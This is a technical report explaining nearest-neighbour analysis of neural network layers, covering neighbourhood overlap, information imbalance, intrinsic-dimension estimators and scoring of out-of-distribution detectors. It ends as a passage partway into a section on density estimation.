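# Nearest-neighbour analysis of neural network representations and its use in detecting out-of-distribution inputs

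## Representations as points, and what it means for an input to be unusual

Nearest-neighbour analysis is a way of studying a trained neural network through the inputs that it places close together. A network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list. Researchers record these lists for thousands of inputs, find each input's nearest neighbours, and repeat this at other layers or on other networks. The same measurements can help detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which the network's output may be worthless.

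### From an input to a cloud of points

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels enters a neural network as 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. Each neuron in a layer then produces one number, its activation. The layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector called the input's representation at that layer. A vector with *m* entries is a point in *m*-dimensional space, so each layer turns a set of inputs into a set of points.

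Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, studied a 104-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture enters the network as 3,072 numbers. Its representation grows to 65,536 numbers at the end of the first large block of layers, then shrinks to 256 near the end of the network and 10 at the output. They ran 10,000 test pictures through the network, which gave one point per picture in each of these spaces. A distance of 5 in the space with 65,536 coordinates has no obvious equivalent in the space with ten, but every space contains the same pictures, and in each one we can find which pictures lie closest to a given one.

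Representing a text as a single point requires a further choice, because a language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the earlier ones. Researchers often use the last token's vector to represent the whole text, since it draws on every token. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, build their point clouds for three language models from 10,000 passages.

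The arrangement of the points changes with depth in the network. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, tracked photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through a 152-layer classifier. At layer 34, the points formed a single dense region with no sign of the classes. By layer 97, there were two regions, one of animals and one of objects. Regions for individual classes emerged only around layer 140.

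### Many coordinates, few directions of variation

Data with 65,536 coordinates need not vary in 65,536 independent ways. An example in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses 64 photographs of one person, all taken from the front, with the lamp in a different place each time. Each photograph, shrunk to 32 by 28 pixels, is a point with 896 coordinates. Moving the lamp changes hundreds of pixel values at once, but two angles are enough to specify its position. The 64 points therefore lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the 896-dimensional space.

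A manifold is a curved set of this kind, which looks flat up close. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data, such as images and text, lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is much smaller than the number of coordinates in the data. A layer's data manifold is the set near which the representations of real inputs are supposed to lie.

The manifold hypothesis is an assumption, and the lamp example fits it unusually well because the photographer held everything else still. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial for natural images and repeats two arguments in its favour. First, small changes in contrast or brightness turn any image into other, very similar images, so images have close neighbours. Second, pixels chosen at random almost never make a meaningful picture, so real images must occupy a tiny part of the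 space. These arguments support concentration in a small region but don't show that the region is one smooth surface. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image collections look more like several disconnected manifolds of different dimension.

The strongest evidence against the idea that representations lie on a smooth surface comes from Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. On a smooth *d*-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small radius *r* of a given point grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r* gives a roughly straight line with slope *d*. They tested for sudden changes in this slope around individual tokens in four language models and found statistically highly significant changes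 in all four. The test covers only the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so it does not directly measure how representations of whole sentences are arranged in later layers. However, Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such irregularities carry through to the output of a typical transformer, the type of network behind these models.

Finding an input's neighbours requires only a distance, not the manifold hypothesis. The hypothesis matters more for estimating dimension or density from neighbour distances, because these estimates assume that the data are smooth at small scales.

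### Distances and neighbour lists

Two distances are in common use. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b)=1-\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbours. The Euclidean distances from the point (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, 0) are 4.24 and 1, so (1, 0) is closer. The cosine distances are 0 and 0.29, so (4, 4) is closer, because it points in the same direction as (1, 1). If every vector is first rescaled to length one, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance.

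No theorem determines which similarity measure to choose. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) advises checking that the points a measure ranks as most similar really are related in the application, and adds that how it scores dissimilar points matters much less. The choice of layer matters too. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that an input can be close to others in raw pixels but far from them in a network's representation.

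The neighbourhood of an input is the set of *k* other inputs whose representations are closest to its own under the chosen distance. Drawing an arrow from every point to each of its *k* neighbours produces the k-nearest-neighbour graph (k-NN graph). Some arrows may run in only one direction. For example, a stray point's neighbours will include members of the nearest dense group, but each of those members has *k* closer points, so the stray point is not among its neighbours. If a method needs an undirected graph, the analyst links two points if either is a neighbour of the other or, more strictly, only if both are neighbours of each other.

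The alternative is to fix a radius and count all points within it as neighbours. This works badly when some regions are denser than others, as von Luxburg illustrates with points scattered over two crescents and a looser round cluster. At a radius of 0.3, the points within a crescent are tightly connected while those in the round cluster have hardly any links. A fixed *k* adapts to both, and she recommends it as the first choice. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) reports the same problem in network representations, where fixed-radius graphs fall into many disconnected pieces when compared with graphs that use *k* between 3 and 20 and have about as many links. A fixed *k* also makes layers easier to compare, because multiplying every activation by ten changes no neighbour list but would make a radius chosen beforehand useless.

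Unlike in a fixed-radius graph, the number of neighbours in a k-NN graph does not reflect how crowded the region is, as *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) stresses. In *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2000), Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford found *k* easier to set than a radius but warned that it can mislead when the dimension of the data varies from place to place, so they used a fixed radius for handwritten digits. The most awkward consequence is that even a point far from all the others gets *k* neighbours. The distance to the *k*-th neighbour still reflects crowding, because it is small in dense regions and large in empty ones, so careful researchers record the distances as well as the neighbours.

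### Local and global questions

Two clouds of points representing the same inputs can be compared locally, by checking whether each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, or globally, by checking whether all the distances match. These comparisons can disagree. For example, suppose six inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 10, 11 and 12.1. If the last three each move 90 further along the line, every input keeps the same nearest neighbour, although the distances between the two groups grow roughly tenfold. If instead only the second input moves, from 1 to 1.1, no distance changes by more than 0.1, but that input's nearest neighbour switches from the first input to the third.

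Curvature is another reason to treat short and long distances differently. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) uses the example of ethanol, a molecule whose nine atoms have 27 coordinates but whose shape depends mostly on two angles of rotation. A straight line between two very different shapes passes through arrangements of atoms that are physically impossible, so its length is a poor measure of the path the molecule takes between them. Between neighbouring points, as Tenenbaum and colleagues note, the straight line is a good approximation to the path along the surface. Local measurements are therefore preferable where the surface is curved and the sample is dense. Long distances still show how the groups lie relative to one another, and an analyst who keeps only neighbour lists loses that information.

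### Kinds of unusual input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests for OOD detectors, makes this precise by requiring that OOD inputs fall in regions with practically no probability under the training distribution. Its example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. The classifier has no correct answer to give, and Salehi and colleagues note that models can assign misleading confidence values to such inputs.

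Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but belong to different classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a small photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it also shows a single everyday object. Far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits or patches of texture, differ in general appearance as well. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets for CIFAR-10 into near and far by content. For ImageNet, they sort by how well existing detectors perform, because its thousand classes cover so much that near and far are hard to separate by content. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the test sets labelled near-OOD are the ones on which existing detectors did poorly.

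There is less agreement about how to classify a familiar class seen in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention, on the ground that the classifier should be able to handle such inputs. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead counts scenes in fog, rain, snow or at night as OOD. That convention seems more useful for driving, but the difference means that results from the two literatures do not measure the same thing.

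The remaining kinds involve an attacker. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a change, typically too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat slightly can make the network classify it as a truck. The altered photograph is very close to the original in pixel space but ends up on the other side of a class boundary, so their representations must move apart somewhere between the first layer and the last. Gafvert and colleagues raise the possibility that the network folds its cloud of points and so brings unrelated inputs close together, but they do not test this on attacks.

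A backdoored input contains a trigger that an attacker taught the network to respond to during training. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data, all labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Such an input may not strictly be OOD, because the training data contained others like it.

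### Scoring a detector

A detector based on neighbours needs a reference set, the stored representations of known in-distribution inputs. It compares each new input with this set and computes a score, defined here so that more unusual inputs score higher. The operator chooses a threshold, flags inputs that score above it, and accepts the rest.

Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.6, and five OOD inputs score as follows.

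| Score of OOD input | In-distribution scores below it | Accepted at a threshold of 2.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | yes |
| 2.2 | 4 | yes |
| 2.9 | 5 | no |
| 3.4 | 5 | no |
| 4.1 | 5 | no |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. There are 25 pairs, and the middle column sums to 21, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

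FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, the threshold must accept all five, so it is 2.6. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few most unusual in-distribution inputs. If the input that scored 2.6 had scored 1.8, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.88.

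Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, instead treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their version is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. This gives 60% on the same ten scores.

Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but their rarity matters a great deal in practice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A detector with an FPR95 of 40%, set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, will catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms.

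Neighbourhoods have two uses in this report. The first is to describe a network. Researchers compare the nearest neighbours of each input at two layers by measuring neighbourhood overlap, the fraction of neighbours that the two layers share, averaged over inputs. They also use the distances to neighbours to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. The second use is to monitor the inputs to a deployed network. The simplest method flags an input if its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set is too far away.

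## Comparing neighbour lists between layers

Measuring neighbourhood overlap requires nothing from a network beyond the representations of one set of inputs at two layers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run *n* inputs through the network and store the representation of each at every layer of interest.
2. At each layer, compute the distances between the inputs.
3. For each input, list the *k* other inputs closest to it.
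4. Compare each input's list at one layer with its list at the other.
5. Average the result over all inputs.

The two layers being compared can have different numbers of coordinates and can even belong to different networks, as long as both networks process the same inputs.

### Two ways to score a pair of lists

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, introduced neighbourhood overlap to compare the layers of image classifiers. Write $N_l(i)$ for the neighbourhood of input *i* at layer *l*. The overlap between layers *l* and *m* is

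$$\chi(l,m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_l(i)\cap N_m(i)|}{k}$$

The numerator counts the neighbours that input *i* has at both layers. The score is 1 if every input keeps all its neighbours and 0 if no input keeps any.

Hryniowski and Wong (2020), in *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the same lists but divide by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists together. They call the result Nearest Neighbour Topological Similarity. It is the average Jaccard overlap:

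$$J(l,m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_l(i)\cap N_m(i)|}{|N_l(i)\cup N_m(i)|}$$

For a single input, each score determines the other. If the two lists share *s* neighbours, they contain 2*k* − *s* distinct ones, because adding the lengths counts the shared neighbours twice. With *o* = *s*/*k* for that input's overlap, the Jaccard overlap is

$$\frac{s}{2k-s}=\frac{o}{2-o}$$

Suppose there are six inputs, a to f, with *k* = 2, and a has the neighbours {b, c} at one layer and {b, d} at the next. One of its two neighbours is the same, so its overlap is 1/2. The two lists name three distinct inputs, so its Jaccard overlap is 1/3. Both values are only slightly above chance. Two inputs drawn at random from the other five would include any given neighbour with probability 2/5, so the chance level is 2/5 for overlap and 3/10 for Jaccard overlap. With thousands of inputs and a small *k*, both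 chance levels are close to zero.

The conversion formula does not hold for averages, and the two average scores can rank pairs of layers differently. Suppose that between one pair of layers, half the inputs keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none. Both averages are then 0.5. If every input keeps three of its five neighbours between another pair, the average overlap is higher, at 0.6, but the average Jaccard overlap is lower, at 0.43. This happens because Jaccard overlap gives partly matching lists a lower score than overlap does. An average Jaccard overlap from one study therefore cannot be compared with an average overlap from another without the scores of the individual inputs.

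### The LeNet-5 study and the choice of *k*

Hryniowski and Wong tried their score on LeNet-5, an early and very small image classifier, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the network into eleven operations, found the neighbour lists at the input and after each operation, and compared the lists between every pair of these stages. Each of LeNet-5's three convolutional layers begins with a convolution, which slides small filters over the image. A step called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and in the first two layers a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each small patch. Matrix multiplications near the output turn the result into scores for the ten digits.

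The grid of scores had a block pattern at all four values of *k* tested (15, 100, 6,000 and 12,000). Operations within one layer produced lists more like one another than like those from other layers, with a visible step in the scores at the start of each new layer. In this network, the conventional boundaries between layers therefore match real changes in the neighbourhoods.

The scores rose for all pairs of operations as *k* grew from 15 to 6,000. Chance explains only a little of the rise, because two random lists drawn from MNIST's 60,000 training images have a Jaccard overlap of almost zero at *k* = 15 and about 0.05 at *k* = 6,000. The scores fell between *k* = 6,000 and 12,000, most clearly near the output, even though the overlap expected by chance doubles to about 0.11.

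Hryniowski and Wong attribute the fall to the size of the classes. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, and the network's last operations gather images of the same digit together. A list of 6,000 then consists mostly of images of one digit, and it changes little under any operation that moves them as a group. About half of a list of 12,000 must be images of other digits, and those change more easily. The explanation is plausible, though they do not report how many members of each list show the same digit. When *k* reaches *n* − 1, each list contains every other input, so the score is 1 for any network.

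To study small neighbourhoods, *k* should therefore be well below the number of inputs per class. Doimo and colleagues used *k* = 30 with 300 ImageNet photographs per class. Their curves kept the same shape over a wide range of *k*, and a sharp change near the output became hard to see only at *k* = 300. In their paper on *DADApy*, a software package for this kind of analysis, Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022) repeat the advice that *k* matters little while it is much smaller than *n*, but they base it on the same ImageNet experiments. Very small values of *k* can make scores unstable. At *k* = 1, each input scores either 0 or 1, so a tiny movement can flip its score.

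### Following individual pairs

An average does not show which neighbours changed, or whether a lost neighbour came back. For example, an input might have the neighbour lists {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, c} at three successive layers. The first and third lists are identical, although d replaced c in the second.

Hryniowski and Wong's second method, Nearest Neighbour Topological Persistence, keeps this history by recording the layer at which each pair of inputs become neighbours and the last layer before they stop. Two inputs count as neighbours if either is on the other's list. The definition tolerates gaps of up to a chosen number of consecutive layers, so with a tolerance of one, c would persist through all three layers of the example. The published results use a tolerance of zero, so a pair's run ends as soon as one operation separates the two inputs, and a new run begins if they become neighbours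 again.

With *k* = 15, about 28,700 pairs of digits in LeNet-5 remained neighbours in every layer from input to output. The published counts add up to about 666,000 neighbour pairs at the input, so 4% lasted. The first convolution separated about 455,000 of the input pairs. Hryniowski and Wong suggest that the pairs that last are true neighbours on the data manifold, but near-duplicate digits would produce the same result.

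The largest group of pairs that remained neighbours for more than one operation numbered about 286,000. The second convolution made them neighbours, they stayed so through the ReLU and pooling steps that followed, and the third convolution separated them. Hryniowski and Wong found no such relationship between the other convolutions and did not explain this one.

They nevertheless propose the third convolution and its ReLU step as candidates for removal. One reason is that the lists just before this layer resemble those at the following matrix multiplication almost as closely as the lists just after it do (a difference of about 0.05). The other is that they interpret the counts as showing that most existing pairs remain after the layer. They did not test the suggestion by removing anything, and the counts do not support the second reason. Summing the counts over all earlier starting points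 gives the number of pairs that reached each convolution and the number that remained after it.

| Convolution | Neighbour pairs just before it | Pairs that survived it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666,000 | 211,000 | 32% |
| Second | 653,000 | 145,000 | 22% |
| Third | 661,000 | 58,000 | 9% |

The third convolution separated more pairs of neighbours than either of the others. This does not prove that the network needs that layer, because with 6,000 other images of the same digit available, all fifteen of an image's neighbours can be replaced without affecting its classification. Only removing the layer and measuring accuracy would show whether the network needs it. Even then, one small network trained on an easy set of images would be weak evidence about layers in general.

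Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on four language models with 32 layers each, but tracked loops of neighbours instead of pairs. At each layer, they linked the last-token representation of each text to its four nearest neighbours and filled in every triangle whose three corners were all linked. A hole is a closed chain of links around an area that no triangles fill. Their method, called zigzag persistence, counts a hole as continuing into the next layer if it is still there when only the links and triangles present at both layers are kept. A hole can outlast some of the links that formed it, so tracking holes is less sensitive to a single swap of neighbours than tracking pairs.

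Gardinazzi and colleagues then removed blocks of five adjacent layers from different depths and tested the models on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing blocks after the middle of the network reduced it much less, unless they included the last few layers. The blocks that reduced accuracy less came from roughly the depths at which most holes in one layer were also present in the layers around it. They based a pruning rule on this match. The rule computes the average share of holes that each layer has in common with other layers, giving nearby layers the most weight, and removes every layer whose average is within 10% of the maximum.

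Accuracy fell in every test of the rule. Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 65.1% to 53.4% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and from 77.1% to 70.0% on WinoGrande. Gardinazzi and colleagues also removed the same number of layers using two existing criteria, one of which measures how far each layer turns the representation vectors. These two criteria picked the same layers. Across eleven combinations of model and test, the rule based on holes gave higher accuracy than they did in five, equal accuracy in three and lower in three. Neighbour histories carry information about which layers a model can best do without, but on this evidence not clearly more than simpler measures do.

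### Directed lists and computing cost

The overlap formulas use each input's own directed list, which always has *k* members. For methods that need undirected links, the analyst can keep only mutual pairs or accept links in either direction, and the LeNet-5 counts show roughly how much this choice matters. Lists of 15 for 60,000 images contain 900,000 entries but only about 666,000 distinct pairs, so about 234,000 pairs must be mutual.

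Keeping only mutual neighbours would leave an average of 7.8 per image, and Hryniowski and Wong point out that some images might have none. Accepting either direction gives an average of 22.2, but some images may then have orders of magnitude more neighbours than others. Points that appear on very many lists are called hubs, and because the persistence counts accept either direction, a few hubs could account for many of the pairs. Lists of unequal length also have no common *k* to divide by, and the conversion *o*/(2 − *o*) no longer applies.

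Finding the neighbours takes much more computation than comparing the finished lists. A set of 60,000 inputs has 1.8 billion pairs at every layer, and each distance involves all of the layer's coordinates. DADApy saves memory by storing only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours (100 in the published timings). Glielmo and colleagues report that most of its routines take time proportional to the number of points and that an ordinary laptop can analyse a million points within minutes, but their timing test used points with only two coordinates. They note that the time spent on distances grows in proportion to the number of coordinates and may make up most of the total above about 10,000 coordinates. The CIFAR-10 classifier studied by Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues has a layer with 65,536 coordinates, well above that number.

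### Label overlap

If the inputs have known classes, the same lists can be compared with the labels. Label overlap is the average fraction of an input's neighbours that belong to its own class. With $y_i$ for the class of input *i*,

$$\chi(l,\text{labels})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|\{\,j\in N_l(i):y_j=y_i\,\}\right|}{k}$$

The chance level is about one class's share of the data, which is 1/10 for ten equal classes and 1/300 for the 300 ImageNet classes that Doimo and colleagues used. Label overlap in the raw pixels is sometimes a better baseline than chance. They found that it was about 0.78 on MNIST, where most neighbours of a handwritten 7 are already other 7s, so a high value later in the network is largely due to the data. On ImageNet, by contrast, label overlap stays near zero until close to the output.

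Label overlap can fall below 1 even when the classes are perfectly separable. Hryniowski and Wong (2023), in *Systematic Architectural Design of Scale Transformed Attention Condenser DNNs*, use the same formula under the name class similarity and give the example of two clusters of points that move towards each other. When the clusters touch, a straight line still separates them perfectly, but label overlap has fallen from 1 to almost 0.9 because points near the line have neighbours on both sides. Label overlap therefore depends on the gap between classes as well as on whether a boundary can separate them. The same paper describes a classifier for 50 ImageNet classes that reached 100% accuracy on its training images although label overlap never rose above 0.81. Hryniowski and Wong take this as a clear sign of overfitting, meaning that the network fitted its training examples too closely.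 Some of the shortfall could instead come from classes that lie close together without mixing.

They also found that the result depends on how the analyst turns a convolutional layer's output into a vector. The layer outputs a grid with several numbers at each position. If the vector simply lists all these numbers, two pictures of the same object can be far apart merely because the object is slightly further to the left in one of them. Averaging over small patches before computing distances reduces this effect.

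In a 20-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over four-by-four patches of positions raised label overlap at every layer. Eight-by-eight patches brought no further general increase, and averaging over the entire grid lowered the overlap again in the earlier layers, presumably because it discards too much spatial information. These results are averages over eight trained networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Two studies of the same layer can therefore report different neighbours if only one averaged over positions first.

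### Removing redundant neighbours

The members of an ordinary neighbour list may all lie in the same direction from the input, in which case most of them add little information about its surroundings. Non-negative kernel (NNK) graphs thin out such lists. Start with the *K* nearest neighbours of input *i*. For a neighbour *j*, draw the plane that passes through *j* at a right angle to the line from *i* to *j*, and delete any candidate that lies beyond it. With the usual similarity measure, which falls off with squared distance as a Gaussian curve, *j* eliminates another candidate *q* when

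$$d(i,q)^2>d(i,j)^2+d(j,q)^2$$

If *i* is at (0, 0) and *j* is at (1, 0), a candidate at (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 4.25 from *i*. This exceeds 1 + 1.25, so *j* eliminates it. A candidate at (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25, which is less than 1 + 3.25, so it stays. The remaining candidates lie in different directions from the input. Increasing *K* hardly changes their number, because most of the additional candidates lie behind points already chosen. This makes choosing *k* much easier, but requires an extra optimisation for each input.

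Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Wise NNK Graphs*, used these graphs to compare the channels within a single convolutional layer, where a channel is the output of one filter. They built a separate graph for each channel and measured how many of an input's neighbours two channels shared, relative to the average number of neighbours per channel.

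They also proved that if a point is an NNK neighbour in each of two channels, it is also a neighbour when the channels are joined into one vector, provided that it is among the initial candidates there. For a layer with 16 channels, 16 graphs are therefore enough to give a lower limit on the number of neighbours shared in any combination of channels, of which there are more than 65,000. The true number can be higher, because a point that is a neighbour in neither channel can still become one when they are joined.

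In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and analysed with a sample of 1,000 images, channels in the early layers shared many neighbours, and those in the last convolutional layer shared the fewest. Networks trained with more dropout, which switches off random activations during training, had less overlap between channels in the middle layers. Bonet and colleagues hope to use this overlap to find redundant channels, but they warn that less overlap does not necessarily make a better network.

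### Measuring direction with ranks

Neighbourhood overlap has two limitations that changing *k* cannot fix. It treats a neighbour that moves from place *k* to place *k* + 1 the same as one that moves to the far side of the data. It is also symmetric, so it cannot show that neighbours at one layer predict neighbours at another better than the reverse. For example, if a layer squares every number *x*, inputs with similar values of *x* stay close, but inputs at 3 and −3, which were far apart, coincide.

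Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, address both problems with a score called the information imbalance. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in space A. Then rank all the other inputs by distance in space B and note the place of that neighbour. The imbalance from A to B is the average place, rescaled:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{n}\,\big\langle r^{B}\mid r^{A}=1\big\rangle$$

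Here $r^A$ and $r^B$ are the places in the two rankings, and the angle brackets denote an average. If nearest neighbours in A are also nearest in B, the average place is 1 and the imbalance is close to 0. If the two spaces are unrelated, the average place is about *n*/2 and the imbalance is about 1. Lower imbalance therefore means that A predicts B better, whereas for overlap, higher values indicate closer agreement.

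Computing the imbalance in both directions distinguishes four cases. Two values near 0 mean that the spaces are equivalent, and two values near 1 mean that they are independent. One low and one high value mean that one space contains the information in the other. Two similar intermediate values mean that each space contains some information that the other lacks. Glielmo and colleagues checked this on three-dimensional points with very little spread along the third dimension. The scores correctly showed that the first two coordinates were equivalent to all three, that the first coordinate was contained in all three, and that the first and second were independent.

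They proposed comparing hidden layers as a future use. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) did so with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. They began with artificial data in which one set of vectors was a noisy transformation of another. The imbalance was clearly lower from the original to the noisy version than in the other direction. Neighbourhood overlap is symmetric, so it showed only how much the two versions differed.

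One experiment compared DeepSeek-V3's representations of English sentences and their translations at each layer. Averaging the vectors of many tokens gave better prediction between the two sets than using the last token alone, so the common practice of representing a text by its last token misses some of the similarity between a sentence and its translation. When the sentences were randomly re-paired, the imbalance was 1 at every layer, as expected for unrelated data.

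Acevedo and colleagues also compared layers at different depths and found that late layers generally predicted earlier ones better than the reverse. Two texts that are close in a late layer tend to have been fairly close in earlier layers, while many texts that start out close end up apart. The network computes each layer from the one before, so late layers cannot add information about the input. They can still predict earlier layers better because the imbalance measures only how well closeness in one layer predicts closeness in another.

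## Estimating dimension and density from neighbour distances

The distances between inputs and their nearest neighbours, which neighbour lists leave out, can be used to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the data and the density around each input.

### How counts grow with the radius

Suppose that points lie evenly along a line. Doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number, and in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In *d* dimensions, the count therefore grows as the radius to the power *d*, as noted earlier. For an input *x* in a sample of *n*, this gives

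$$\frac{k}{n}\approx\rho(x)\,\omega_d\,r_k^{\,d}$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, $\rho(x)$ is the density (the share of the data per unit of volume), and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. The rate at which $r_k$ grows with *k* gives the dimension, and the size of $r_k$ then gives the density.

The most direct way to find *d* is to measure the slope of log count against log radius. The result can depend heavily on the range of radii used. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) applied a version of this method to 481 video frames of a rotating hand. The shortest distances gave a slope of 19.7 and somewhat longer ones gave 3.9, although the hand moved along a single one-dimensional curve.

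### The ratio of two distances

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each input to its first and second neighbours. TwoNN assumes that the density around each input is constant as far as the second neighbour.

Draw a ball around an input that just reaches its second neighbour. Exactly one other point, the first neighbour, lies inside. With constant density, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ exceeds *x* if the point falls within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$, which has a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the volume. Therefore

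$$P(\mu>x)=x^{-d},\qquad x\ge 1$$

The density has dropped out of the formula, because crowding shortens both distances by the same factor. The formula also implies that $\log\mu$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*d*. The average log ratio over *N* inputs therefore estimates 1/*d*, and

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mu_i}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of *d* that makes the observed ratios most probable. For example, if four inputs have ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262 and 0.405. These add up to 0.945, so the estimate is 4/0.945, or about 4.2.

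Four inputs are far too few for a precise estimate. If the ratios are independent, the margin of an approximate 95% interval is the estimate multiplied by 1.96/√*N*, where *N* is the number of inputs. For these four inputs, the interval runs from 0.1 to 8.4. With 10,000 inputs, the margin would be about 2% of the estimate.

Large ratios strongly affect the estimate, which would fall from 4.2 to 2.4 if the last ratio were 3 instead of 1.5. Facco and colleagues reduce this effect by discarding the largest tenth of the ratios. They then plot minus the logarithm of the share of ratios above *x* against log *x*, which should give a straight line through the origin with slope *d*.

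They tested this on 2,500 points in 20 dimensions, with a few points extremely far out. The estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. Removing the largest tenth made almost no difference for a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 and 13.91) or for the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet (2.01 both times).

### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel estimate the dimension around a single input *x* from its *k* nearest neighbours:

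$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose an input's five nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The natural logarithms of the ratios of the fifth distance to each of the other four add up to 0.84, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.84, or 4.8. Levina and Bickel note that replacing *k* − 1 with *k* − 2 in the numerator removes the bias in large samples, which here lowers the estimate to 3.6.

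The standard deviation of this corrected estimate is about *d*/√(*k* − 3). For an input in a ten-dimensional region with *k* = 20, the standard deviation is about 2.4, even if every assumption holds. Detectors that flag inputs by their local dimension therefore rely on a noisy estimate.

Averaging the local estimates over inputs reduces the noise, but the result depends on the kind of average. Levina and Bickel use the ordinary mean. Doimo uses the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result, because it follows from maximum likelihood. At *k* = 2, the harmonic mean is exactly the TwoNN formula. For the four ratios above, the harmonic mean is 4.2. The ordinary mean is higher, at 5.6, because the ratio of 1.1 alone gives an estimate of 10.5.

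Using more neighbours makes the estimate more precise but requires a stronger assumption. Levina and Bickel's estimator assumes constant density out to the *k*-th neighbour, whereas TwoNN assumes it only out to the second. Gride, an extension of TwoNN described by Doimo, compares the distances to neighbours *k* and 2*k* and assumes constant density out to neighbour 2*k*. Each method also assumes the data have a single dimension within that range. Combining the results into one number assumes the dimension is the same everywhere.

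### From distance to density

Rearranging the first formula of this section gives the k-NN density estimate:

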